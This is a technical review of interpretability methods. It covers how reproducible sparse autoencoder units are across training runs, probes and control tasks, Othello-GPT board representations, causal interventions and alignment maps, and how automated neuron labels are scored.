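In a looser test, a unit passed if the encoder and decoder pairings gave it the same partner, however poor the match. Between 67% and 85% of units passed, but some had little in common with their partners. One unit responded to medical words, particularly about cancer, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, not the seed, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 30%, but they do show that two SAEs can do similar work with different units.

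To study the units that fail to recur, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and estimated how likely each unit was to reappear. Removing stable units harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable units to compensate for their being active less often. Labels for unstable units mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable units, whose labels more often described phrases and grammatical roles.

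They also offer an explanation for the instability. Suppose several concepts lie in one plane of activation space. One run may place its units at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in that plane, and another at 30, 90 and 150. With a strict enough threshold for matching units, none would recur, even though both runs had found the same plane. This is the rotation problem from factor analysis, confined to part of the space. In an artificial test with 80 ordinary directions and 20 that shared a plane, the ordinary directions recurred in nearly every run and the others in about a quarter of runs.

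In GPT-2, the directions of the unstable units in one run closely predicted the space that unstable units covered in another. By the researchers' measure, that space has roughly 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole activation space, so finding it again is less impressive and leaves little specific to label. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that shared subspaces may not explain every unstable unit. Longer training didn't eliminate unstable units, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

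Their control experiment is the best reason to take stable units seriously. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable units disappeared. Automatic labels could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had also found, so the failure was visible in the repeatability results but not in the label scores.

Training a hundred SAEs to check one label would take a lot of compute, but Lim and colleagues found that six simple measurements from a single run distinguished stable from unstable units with an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. The best single predictor was how close a unit's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours. Units in crowded regions recurred most, although the researchers had expected isolated units to, because a crowded region seems to leave more ways to place the axes. The crowded units' matches were active on the same tokens, so they weren't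 just other units that happened to be nearby.

These experiments probably overstate how repeatable SAEs are, because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the data in the same order. Lim and colleagues also point out that two units can respond to the same inputs without playing the same causal role.

### Splitting, absorption and finer units

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) showed that the units an SAE finds vary with the size of its dictionary, which is the number of units it learns. The paper also used a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, to break down the units of the first into more specific ones. If a unit has parts that someone could also label, it is hard to claim that the unit is a basic element of the model.

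Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE replaces one broad unit with several narrow ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains this using pets as an example. An SAE with one unit available for pets will learn a general "pet" direction. With two, it does best to learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", because each animal then needs only one active unit, but no unit is active for all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, so the general unit should return.

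They found such a case in SAEs for a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. The table shows how often the best unit for "starts with a" was active on inputs with each of four beginnings.

| Units in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

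A researcher with only the middle SAE might conclude that the model has no variable for the first letter. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active units as the largest, so both the number of units and the researcher's limit on how many could be active caused the splitting.

In feature absorption, a general unit stays off for some inputs that its label covers because a more specific unit carries the same information. In an example that Paulo and Belrose take from earlier work, an SAE has one unit for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Since "lion" always starts with L, the SAE can add the L direction to the lion unit and leave the general unit off, so that one fewer unit is active. The label "starts with L" then appears to be wrong for "lion", although the reconstruction still contains the information. Someone who judges the label only by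 the unit's activity might change it to "starts with L, except lion", but that exception comes from how the SAE reduces the number of active units, not from a distinction the model makes.

### One structure at different grain?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that two dictionaries may describe the same structure at different levels of detail. On this view, an SAE with a variable for "pet" doesn't contradict one with separate variables for "dog" and "cat".

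Peng and colleagues turn this reply into a theory. They start from the common assumption that activations are sums of directions, which they call "atomic". They prove that, under further conditions, larger SAEs with suitable sparsity recover more of these directions, starting with the most common. Many units in a small SAE should therefore reappear in every larger one. In tests on two embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 units had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 units. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. The median overlap for principal component analysis across pairs of collections was 1%, so similar data alone can't easily explain the overlap between SAEs.

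One unit in the 4,096-unit SAE was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In the largest SAE, separate units covered each of these. The theory also suggests that the first unit is a mixture of the three, formed because the small SAE had limited capacity, rather than a single variable that should be labeled "transform".

This is good evidence that many dictionaries differ mainly in granularity. But the 70% that persist are only about 2,900 directions, 2% of those in the largest SAE, and nobody has tested whether most of the others would persist in a still larger one. Peng and colleagues also varied size and data but not the seed, and they studied only embedding models.

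Differences in grain can't explain every disagreement between analyses. For example, units at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane are no finer or coarser than units at 30, 90 and 150. Squires and Ravikumar prove this more generally with an example in which two sets of concepts produce exactly the same distribution of activations, and neither is a coarser version of the other. To attribute a particular disagreement to grain, a researcher has to show how the units of one dictionary combine into those of the other.

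### Different circuits for the same behaviour

The problem affects whole explanations as well as single variables. A circuit is a part of a network that can reproduce some behaviour by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that compute simple logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could fit the same network.

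A network with four internal variables is enough to show how this can happen. Its inputs *A* and *B* are each 0 or 1, and it should answer yes if exactly one of them is 1. The variables are

*p* = max(0, *A* − *B*), *q* = max(0, *B* − *A*), *s* = *A* + *B*, *t* = max(0, *A* + *B* − 1)

and the network answers yes if ½(*p* + *q*) + ½(*s* − 2*t*) is more than ¼. When exactly one input is 1, each half of the sum contributes ½. Otherwise each contributes 0. Someone who deletes *s* and *t* still gets the right answer on all four inputs, and so does someone who deletes *p* and *q*.

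The first researcher would report that the network checks whether one input is on without the other. The second would report that it counts the inputs that are on and makes a correction if both are. Each has found a circuit that works, but the network uses both. The researchers would discover this if they checked the sum as well as the answer, because deleting either pair halves the sum.

### Consequences for the four views

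The stable units give the most support to the view that the right variables can be recovered. About half the units in GPT-2's Top-K SAEs recurred in nearly every run, and hardly any did when the model had random weights, so the SAEs must be finding something that training put there. The other units don't support this view. Where only a subspace recurs, researchers should label the subspace and leave the individual axes unnamed. Recurrence also doesn't prove that the variables are the right ones, since every run could favour the same convenient mixture, such as "pet and dog". Some of the theorems guarantee at best a looser correspondence, in which a few variables in one analysis match one in another, and the strict one-to-one tests don't measure that.

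On the view that the model's use of a variable fixes its label, disagreement between SAEs matters less, because an SAE only supplies candidates. Later layers could still use a direction found in only one of 96 runs. The removal experiments suggest that this is uncommon, though removing units in bulk doesn't show whether any particular one is used. The circuits are a more serious problem for this view because they show that a test of use can also return several answers, at least if it checks only whether the behaviour survives.

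Someone who reports a range of labels for a variable has so far assumed that other runs would find the same variable. The seed experiments suggest also reporting how often they do, for example "dog to canine, matched in 90 of 95 other runs". For a split or absorbed unit, the range should also cover units from SAEs of other sizes. For example, the label "starts with L, except lion" would look much less plausible if the general unit in a larger SAE were also active on "lion".

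Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's units as a useful way to divide up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. This is close to the view that labels are tools. Their results support the recommendation, but they don't show that there is no fact about which division is right. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, the runs disagreed even though the true directions existed and each run had nearly found them. Anyone who holds the tool view also has to explain why so many units recur when nobody chose them for their usefulness.

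## Can probes and interventions separate rival labels?

A unit that reappears in every training run can still fit several labels. Researchers usually use probes and interventions to choose between them. Both methods can rule out labels, but both can also give the same result under two rival labels, and some versions of each will support a wrong label.

### What a successful probe establishes

To train a probe, researchers collect inputs for which they know the answer, such as sentences marked as having a singular or a plural subject. They run the model on each sentence, record the activations *h* at one layer, and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe predicts the marks. Then they test the probe on new sentences.

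A linear probe, softmax(*Wh*), takes one weighted sum of the activations *h* for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities. A nonlinear probe, softmax(*W*₁ReLU(*W*₂*h*)), has an extra layer, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This lets it combine activations in more complicated ways.

Suppose that the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both singular or both plural in 90% of the test sentences, and that the activations encode only the number of the nearest noun. A probe trained to predict whether the subject is singular or plural will be right on those sentences and wrong on the other 10%, such as "the keys to the cabinet are here", where the two nouns differ in number. Seeing 90% accuracy, a researcher might label the direction the probe uses "plural subject", even though it tracks the nearest noun.

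A probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how this could happen with Othello-GPT, the model trained on lists of Othello moves. Its activations might contain only the moves so far. A probe that learned the rules during its own training could compute the board from those moves, even if the model never did. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) gives an extreme example, in which developers attach a language model to an image encoder with fixed weights and train the language model to write captions. The language model is technically a probe of the encoder, but nobody would conclude from its captions that the encoder represents English.

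This is one reason many researchers prefer linear probes, which can compute less themselves. But a linear probe can miss information that is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example in which two features share a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂, where each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The best linear probe explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. A probe with a ReLU recovers both features correctly unless both are present at once, and explains 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of the variance of each, which is 99% when *p* is 0.01. A low score for a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a feature.

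### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, with probes that assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help here, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

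| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 middle units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 middle units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe learned random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher accuracy may come from how easily a probe can recognise individual words there.

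Other researchers questioned the control task. Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas its random tag never changes. The ideal way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so the task doesn't much resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting scored 74% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the tags to someone who has the activations, which penalises a probe for needing a lot of capacity or data. They report that, unlike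 selectivity, this measure doesn't require careful tuning of the probes.

Control tasks remain in use. The survey by Barez and colleagues presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on shuffled labels. On a task with two equally common answers, the control probes scored within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

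A gap that large makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't distinguish between correlated properties. The probe that reads the nearest noun would also do far better on real labels than on shuffled ones, even though "plural subject" would be the wrong label for what it reads.

### One board, two sets of labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move has to trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random games. They represented each move as one of 60 symbols, one for every square except the four that start with a disc, and gave the model no information about where the squares were. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before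 training and 0.01% after.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the model's eight layers.

| Model | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained model is a control for Goldstein and Levinstein's worry that the nonlinear probes might have worked out the board from the list of moves. If the probes had done this, they should have had some success with the untrained model too, since its activations also preserve information about the moves. But on that model they did hardly better than linear probes. This suggests that training had put something like a board into the activations, though it isn't conclusive, because random weights might store the moves in a form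 that is harder to read.

The linear probes apparently detected which squares had discs but not the discs' colours. About 47% of the squares in the data were occupied, so a probe that detected every disc but picked its colour at random would be wrong on about half of those squares, or 23.5% of the total. The linear probes did little better than that. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was nonlinear.

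Linear probes worked once Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". Black was "mine" on odd-numbered steps and white on even-numbered ones. The probes reached high accuracy by the fourth layer. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), their error rate fell below 10%.

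Writing the conversion between the two sets of labels as a formula shows why linear probes failed on the colours. Let *s* be 1 for a black disc, −1 for a white one and 0 for an empty square, and let *t* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If *m* is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", then

*m* = *s* × *t* and *s* = *m* × *t*

because *t* × *t* is always 1. A linear probe can only add activations, not multiply them. If the model has one direction for *m* and another for *t*, a linear probe can read *m* directly but can't compute *s*. On Black's turns *m* equals *s*, and on White's turns it is the reverse, so over a whole game the two relations roughly cancel and the probe has little to go on. A nonlinear probe can combine *m* and *t* and recover the colour.

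Hazineh and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, explain why the label "mine" suits Othello-GPT better than the "black" and "white" a person watching the game would use. The model has to predict moves for each player in turn, and the rules are the same for both players when discs are described as one's own or the opponent's.

Both groups also intervened. Li and colleagues chose a board that differed from the real one in a single square, and then adjusted the activations *x* until the nonlinear probe reported the altered board. They did this in small steps,

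*x* ← *x* − α∂*L*/∂*x*

where *L* measures how far the probe's report is from the altered board and α is the step size. They repeated the edit in later layers, because those layers also take in information about the original board. The model's predictions then shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board.

This is good evidence that the model uses its representation of the board, but it doesn't separate the two labels. On any one turn, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine" or from "mine" to "yours". The experiment by Nanda and colleagues is more useful because they flipped squares by adding one of the linear probe's directions to the activations, and the same "mine" direction has to work for both players.

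Later work has strengthened the case that such models represent the board, but it hasn't changed the choice of label much. Hazineh and colleagues found that linear probes worked even on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In some cases, all seven reached up to 99% accuracy when the researchers matched the models' internal representations to board positions without using paired examples. But Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) note in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that careful studies found Othello-GPT also relies on various brittle rules of thumb. Even a correct label for the board variables therefore explains only part of its play.

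### Removing a property

Harding's test of use, which removes a property and checks whether the model gets worse in the expected way, needs a reliable method of removal. One method is iterative null-space projection, in which researchers train a linear probe for the property, find the direction **w** that it uses, and delete that direction from the activations. If **w** has length 1, this replaces *h* with

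*h* − (**w**ᵀ*h*)**w**

They then train a new probe on what is left and repeat until linear probes fail, because a property can lie along more than one direction. *Refit the Probe* makes a related point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A model that still works after losing one direction may be using the same information from another.

Williams and colleagues report Harding's criticism that this method can't separate the content a researcher has in mind from confounding content. In the example of the two nouns, the activations represent only the nearest noun's number, so a probe for the subject's number finds the direction for the nearest noun's number instead. Deleting that direction makes the probe fail and makes the model choose the wrong verb form more often, as it would if the activations represented the subject's number. If the activations represented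 both numbers, the probe's direction might partly align with both, and deleting it would then damage both.

Researchers can catch some of these cases with a separate probe for the rival property. If that probe's accuracy also falls after the deletion, the experiment hasn't isolated either label. But when two properties always occur together in the data, any direction that predicts one also predicts the other, so this check can't separate them.

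### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

Instead of deleting a direction, researchers can copy its value from another input. If **v** is a direction of length 1, they replace the base input's activations with

*h*_base + (**v**ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base))**v**

which changes them only along **v**. If the output changes as it would for the source, they conclude that **v** carries the property that differs between the two inputs.

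A small invented network shows how this can go wrong. It has three internal variables. The first, *a*, is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers don't use it. The second, *b*, is 0 on every real input, though later layers would respond if it changed. The third, *c*, has the same values as *a*, and the network uses it to choose the verb. The output is 2*b* + *c*, where 1 means "are" and −1 means "is".

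| Variables copied from the plural source | *a* | *b* | *c* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Only *a* | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Only *b* | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The direction halfway between *a* and *b* | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Copying either *a* or *b* alone has no effect, but copying the direction between them produces exactly the output for a plural subject. This happens because the difference in *a* carries into *b* and activates a pathway that real inputs never use. A researcher who saw only the last row would label that direction "plural subject", although the network computes its answer from *c*. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) credits Makelov and colleagues with showing in 2023 that searches for causal directions can produce this kind of illusion by combining a part of the activations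 that has no effect with one that is normally dormant.

Grant and colleagues treat it as one case of a wider problem with interventions, which can create activations that the model would never produce itself. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape other than a box lined up with the axes.

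They also tested three methods used on language models: adding the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping directions found by a trained search. With all three, the difference between altered and natural activations was larger than the difference between two samples of natural activations. The problem could be worse in steering experiments, some of which multiply a unit's value by as much as 15.

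Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix *W* and the unnatural part *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, so that layer's result doesn't change. A departure is harmful when the altered activations switch on a hidden pathway. The output may then confirm the hypothesis by a route that the model doesn't normally take, as in the table, or behaviour may change only in contexts nobody tested. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. An unusual route may be acceptable to someone who only wants to steer the model, but not to someone choosing a label, because the label is supposed to describe how the model ordinarily uses the variable.

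They offer a partial remedy, a penalty in the search that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced departures from natural activations without making the swaps less accurate.

### When the map does the work

The digit network in the discussion of causal abstraction had its variable at one known location. In larger networks, researchers usually have to search for the location. They learn an alignment map φ, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to a variable in the proposed algorithm. To intervene, they apply φ, swap the chosen coordinates between two inputs, apply the inverse φ⁻¹, and run the rest of the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm.

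Most researchers require φ to be linear, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- No layer loses information about the input.
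- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for real models. The proof works because activations that lose no information identify the exact input. The map can therefore compute the algorithm's variable from the input and place it in the coordinates that the researcher will swap. After the swap, the inverse map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map could be doing all the computation attributed to the network, just as a strong probe could compute the Othello board from the moves.

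Experiments suggest that this worry also applies in practice. In one task, a network receives two pairs of short lists of numbers and answers yes if the lists match in both pairs or in neither. A nonlinear map aligned an untrained network with an algorithm for this task more than 80% of the time.

Another task was to complete sentences with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Among the Pythia language models that Sutter and colleagues tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. But nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, including sizes that never learn the task. These scores came from examples that weren't used to train the maps, so testing on new examples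 of the same kind isn't enough to expose the problem.

Linear maps gave much more sensible results. For the model with 410 million parameters, they came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own. An obvious response is therefore to restrict which maps are allowed. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require the map from activations to a world model to belong to a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear ones. They argue that without this restriction, the existence of a map reveals little about the network.

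I think this is a good practical rule, but it relies on an assumption about how models store information. Sutter and colleagues call the result a dilemma because some concepts seem to have nonlinear representations. A linear map will miss these, and there is no agreed way to decide how much extra complexity to allow. The proof is also an extreme case of overfitting, since it needs complete information about the network and the algorithm, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. As with probes, running the same search on an untrained network at least shows how much the map can do without anything the network learned in training.

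The assumption also matters for Othello-GPT. A nonlinear map could multiply *m* by *t* to create a coordinate for "black", and swapping that coordinate would work as well as swapping "mine". The argument for "mine" is that the model represents it as a direction. This is some reason to prefer it, because later layers start by taking weighted sums of the activations and so can read a direction in a single step. But without any preference for simple maps, these experiments would give no basis for choosing "mine" over "black".

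### What each kind of evidence supports

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that researchers can make about a feature. The table lists each claim with examples of evidence that would support it.

| Level | Claim | Example of supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | A probe beats the best guess made without the activations |
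| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of probe can read the feature to a stated accuracy | A linear probe scores well on new inputs and poorly on control tasks |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the feature's own direction, up to order, sign and scale | The data meet the conditions of an identifiability theorem |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | Predictions stay the same with an SAE's output in place of the original |
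| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Flipping an Othello square changes the predicted moves, with no sign of a dormant pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to construct it | A map fitted to some kinds of swap also predicts the results of other kinds |

Evidence for one level can't replace evidence for another. Shi and colleagues point out that a probe can read a feature's value even when the data don't determine the feature's direction, and that a reconstruction can preserve a model's behaviour without reproducing its computation.

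Many disputes about labels arise because people treat evidence for level 2 as evidence for level 5 or 6. The nonlinear probes for black and white discs can recover the colours, but this doesn't show that any later layer uses them. Swapping a coordinate in the nonlinear maps on untrained models changes the output as predicted, which appears to support level 5, but the effect comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned.

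Several levels of evidence can also support two rival labels equally. On Black's turns, "black" and "mine" describe the same squares, so probe scores and interventions from those turns support both labels equally, no matter how accurate the probes are or how large the effects are.

### Tests on which the labels disagree

To narrow a range of labels, researchers need an input or intervention for which the labels imply different results, such as the wolf in the case of "dog" and "canine". Suppose someone has found a direction in Othello-GPT using only positions with Black to move, and wants to know whether to label it "black" or "mine".

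| Test | Prediction of "black" | Prediction of "mine" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the direction on Black's turns | High for black discs | High for black discs |
| Add the direction on Black's turns | Model treats the square as black | Model treats the square as black |
| Read the direction on White's turns | High for black discs | High for white discs |
| Add the direction on White's turns | Model treats the square as black | Model treats the square as white |

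Only the last two tests separate the labels. The direction must also stay fixed between the two sets of turns. A researcher who trained a new probe on White's turns could get a high score for either label, because training would reverse the probe's weights.

The same approach can separate the subject's number from the nearest noun's number. A test set of 1,000 ordinary sentences might contain 100 in which the two differ. A probe that reads the nearest noun's number gets 90% right overall but none of those 100, whereas a probe that reads the subject's number should get nearly all of them. If a probe scores 50% on those sentences, neither label fits well, and the researcher should look for another, such as a mixture of the two or something that resembles both.

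Where possible, the test should use inputs that could occur naturally, which avoids the problem of artificial activations. The rules of the task sometimes supply such inputs. In Othello, a player who has no legal move has to pass, and the opponent then moves twice. A list that records only the moves doesn't mark the pass, so from that point on the odd-numbered steps belong to the other player. The labels "belongs to the player about to move" and "black on odd-numbered steps, white on even-numbered ones" fit the same discs in every game without a pass but predict opposite results after a single pass, so a researcher could compare them without editing the model.

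Sometimes no test can separate two labels. "Mine" and "the same colour as the next disc to be placed" apply to the same squares in every possible game, and no intervention on the model would separate them. "Mine" is shorter, but it may suggest that the model takes a side in the game, which none of these experiments tested.

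## How to score a label when the true one is unknown

Researchers know the rules of Othello, so they can work out by hand where the labels "black" and "mine" disagree. They can't do this for each of the hundred thousand units in a large SAE, so they score most labels automatically. Because they have no true label to compare with, they give a language model the proposed label, but not the variable's activity, and have it predict which texts will activate the variable. The score measures how well the predictions match the real activity.

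### Simulation and detection

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this method along with their labels for GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read a neuron's label and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between predicted and real values:

score = corr(predicted activations, actual activations)

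Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6, and only the third and fifth tokens are years. Given the label "years", GPT-4 might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.98, even though the predictions don't capture the difference between the two years.

Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring 0.8 or more. They object that the simulating model is opaque, so a high score may reflect that model's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the label. Researchers still use the method, and *NeuronScope* (2026) defines its score as the same correlation.

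Simulation takes a lot of compute, and for SAE units much of it goes to predicting exact values that matter little. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that a typical unit is active in fewer than one context in 10,000, so it matters most whether the unit is active at all. The paper therefore treats a label as a classifier. In detection scoring, a language model is given the label and a mixed set of excerpts, and picks the ones that should activate the unit. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model judges whether the marks are in the right places. A label that names the right tokens but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

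With Llama 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 units cost an estimated $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation cost $3,600 in its cheapest form and $18,700 when the model predicted one token at a time. People also rated 81 of the labels. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the two cheaper methods agreed with human ratings about as well as simulation did, or better.

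The mix of excerpts strongly affects what a detection score means. The paper's main experiments used 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts per unit. Suppose the judge, using some label, picks 95 of the activating excerpts and 5 of the non-activating ones. Then 95% of its picks are right. But if only one context in 10,000 activates the unit, the same error rates imply that about one pick in 500 is right, because non-activating contexts far outnumber activating ones. A label that is far too broad can therefore score well on an even mix. One remedy, which McCann credits to Ma and colleagues, is to choose non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones. For the label "dog", these would be texts about wolves and cats rather than tax.

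### How much a score changes when nothing important has

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores are stable enough to use for comparisons. They scored about 250 units at a time, then changed one part of the procedure and scored the same units again. Their measure of agreement is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between units,

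ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where the first variance is between units and the second is within one unit's repeated scores. A value near 1 means that the same units keep getting the high scores. The table gives results for Pythia-160M.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
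| Model that writes the labels | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the labels | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Simulation and detection scores are mostly stable when the wording changes, as they should be. But under simulation, a new draw of examples from the same texts reorders the units almost completely. Averages hide this reordering. Mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, while the ten best units on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing, which agreed best with people in the earlier comparison, was unreliable throughout.

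Some of the disagreement between collections could be real, since a unit may respond to different things in code and in prose. Neuron 221 in BERT, for example, seemed to respond to different things in different corpora. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two similar general collections. A low ICC can also arise if all the units have about equally good labels, because there are then few consistent differences between units to detect. Either way, a small gap between two scores from separate runs is a poor reason to prefer one label over another, and the two labels should at least be scored on the same excerpts.

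### Labels that score well and are wrong

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 of the GPT-2 XL labels that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases the label applied to and put them in sentences. If the label was right, these words and phrases should have activated the neuron. The researchers also searched a large body of text for what activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered it.

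On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the inputs its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores weren't more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), but the group contained only labels with high scores, which makes any relation harder to see.

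Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Simulation used ten excerpts per neuron, five with its highest activations and five chosen at random. Take a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the error can show only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random ones. If a share *p* of all excerpts contain it, the probability is

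1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

For *p* = 0.1%, that is about 0.5%, so the wrong label has a 99.5% chance of looking as good as the right one. The same calculation applies to "dog" and "canine" when wolves are rare in the data. Adding more random excerpts would help slowly, but one excerpt chosen because it contains "2001" would show which label is right. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter post on the original work, reports that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels in light of them.

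Huang and colleagues then tested interventions. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ranked neurons by how strongly their labels tied them to a concept, swapped the activations of the top ones, and compared the results with those from swapping randomly chosen neurons. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as the random ones, but on numbers they did somewhat better.

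Neurons chosen by how selectively they responded to the test words did far better than either group. That method had the advantage of seeing the test inputs, but its results show that more effective neurons existed and the labels didn't lead to them. But the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the expected answer, so some of the failure may come from treating neurons as the variables.

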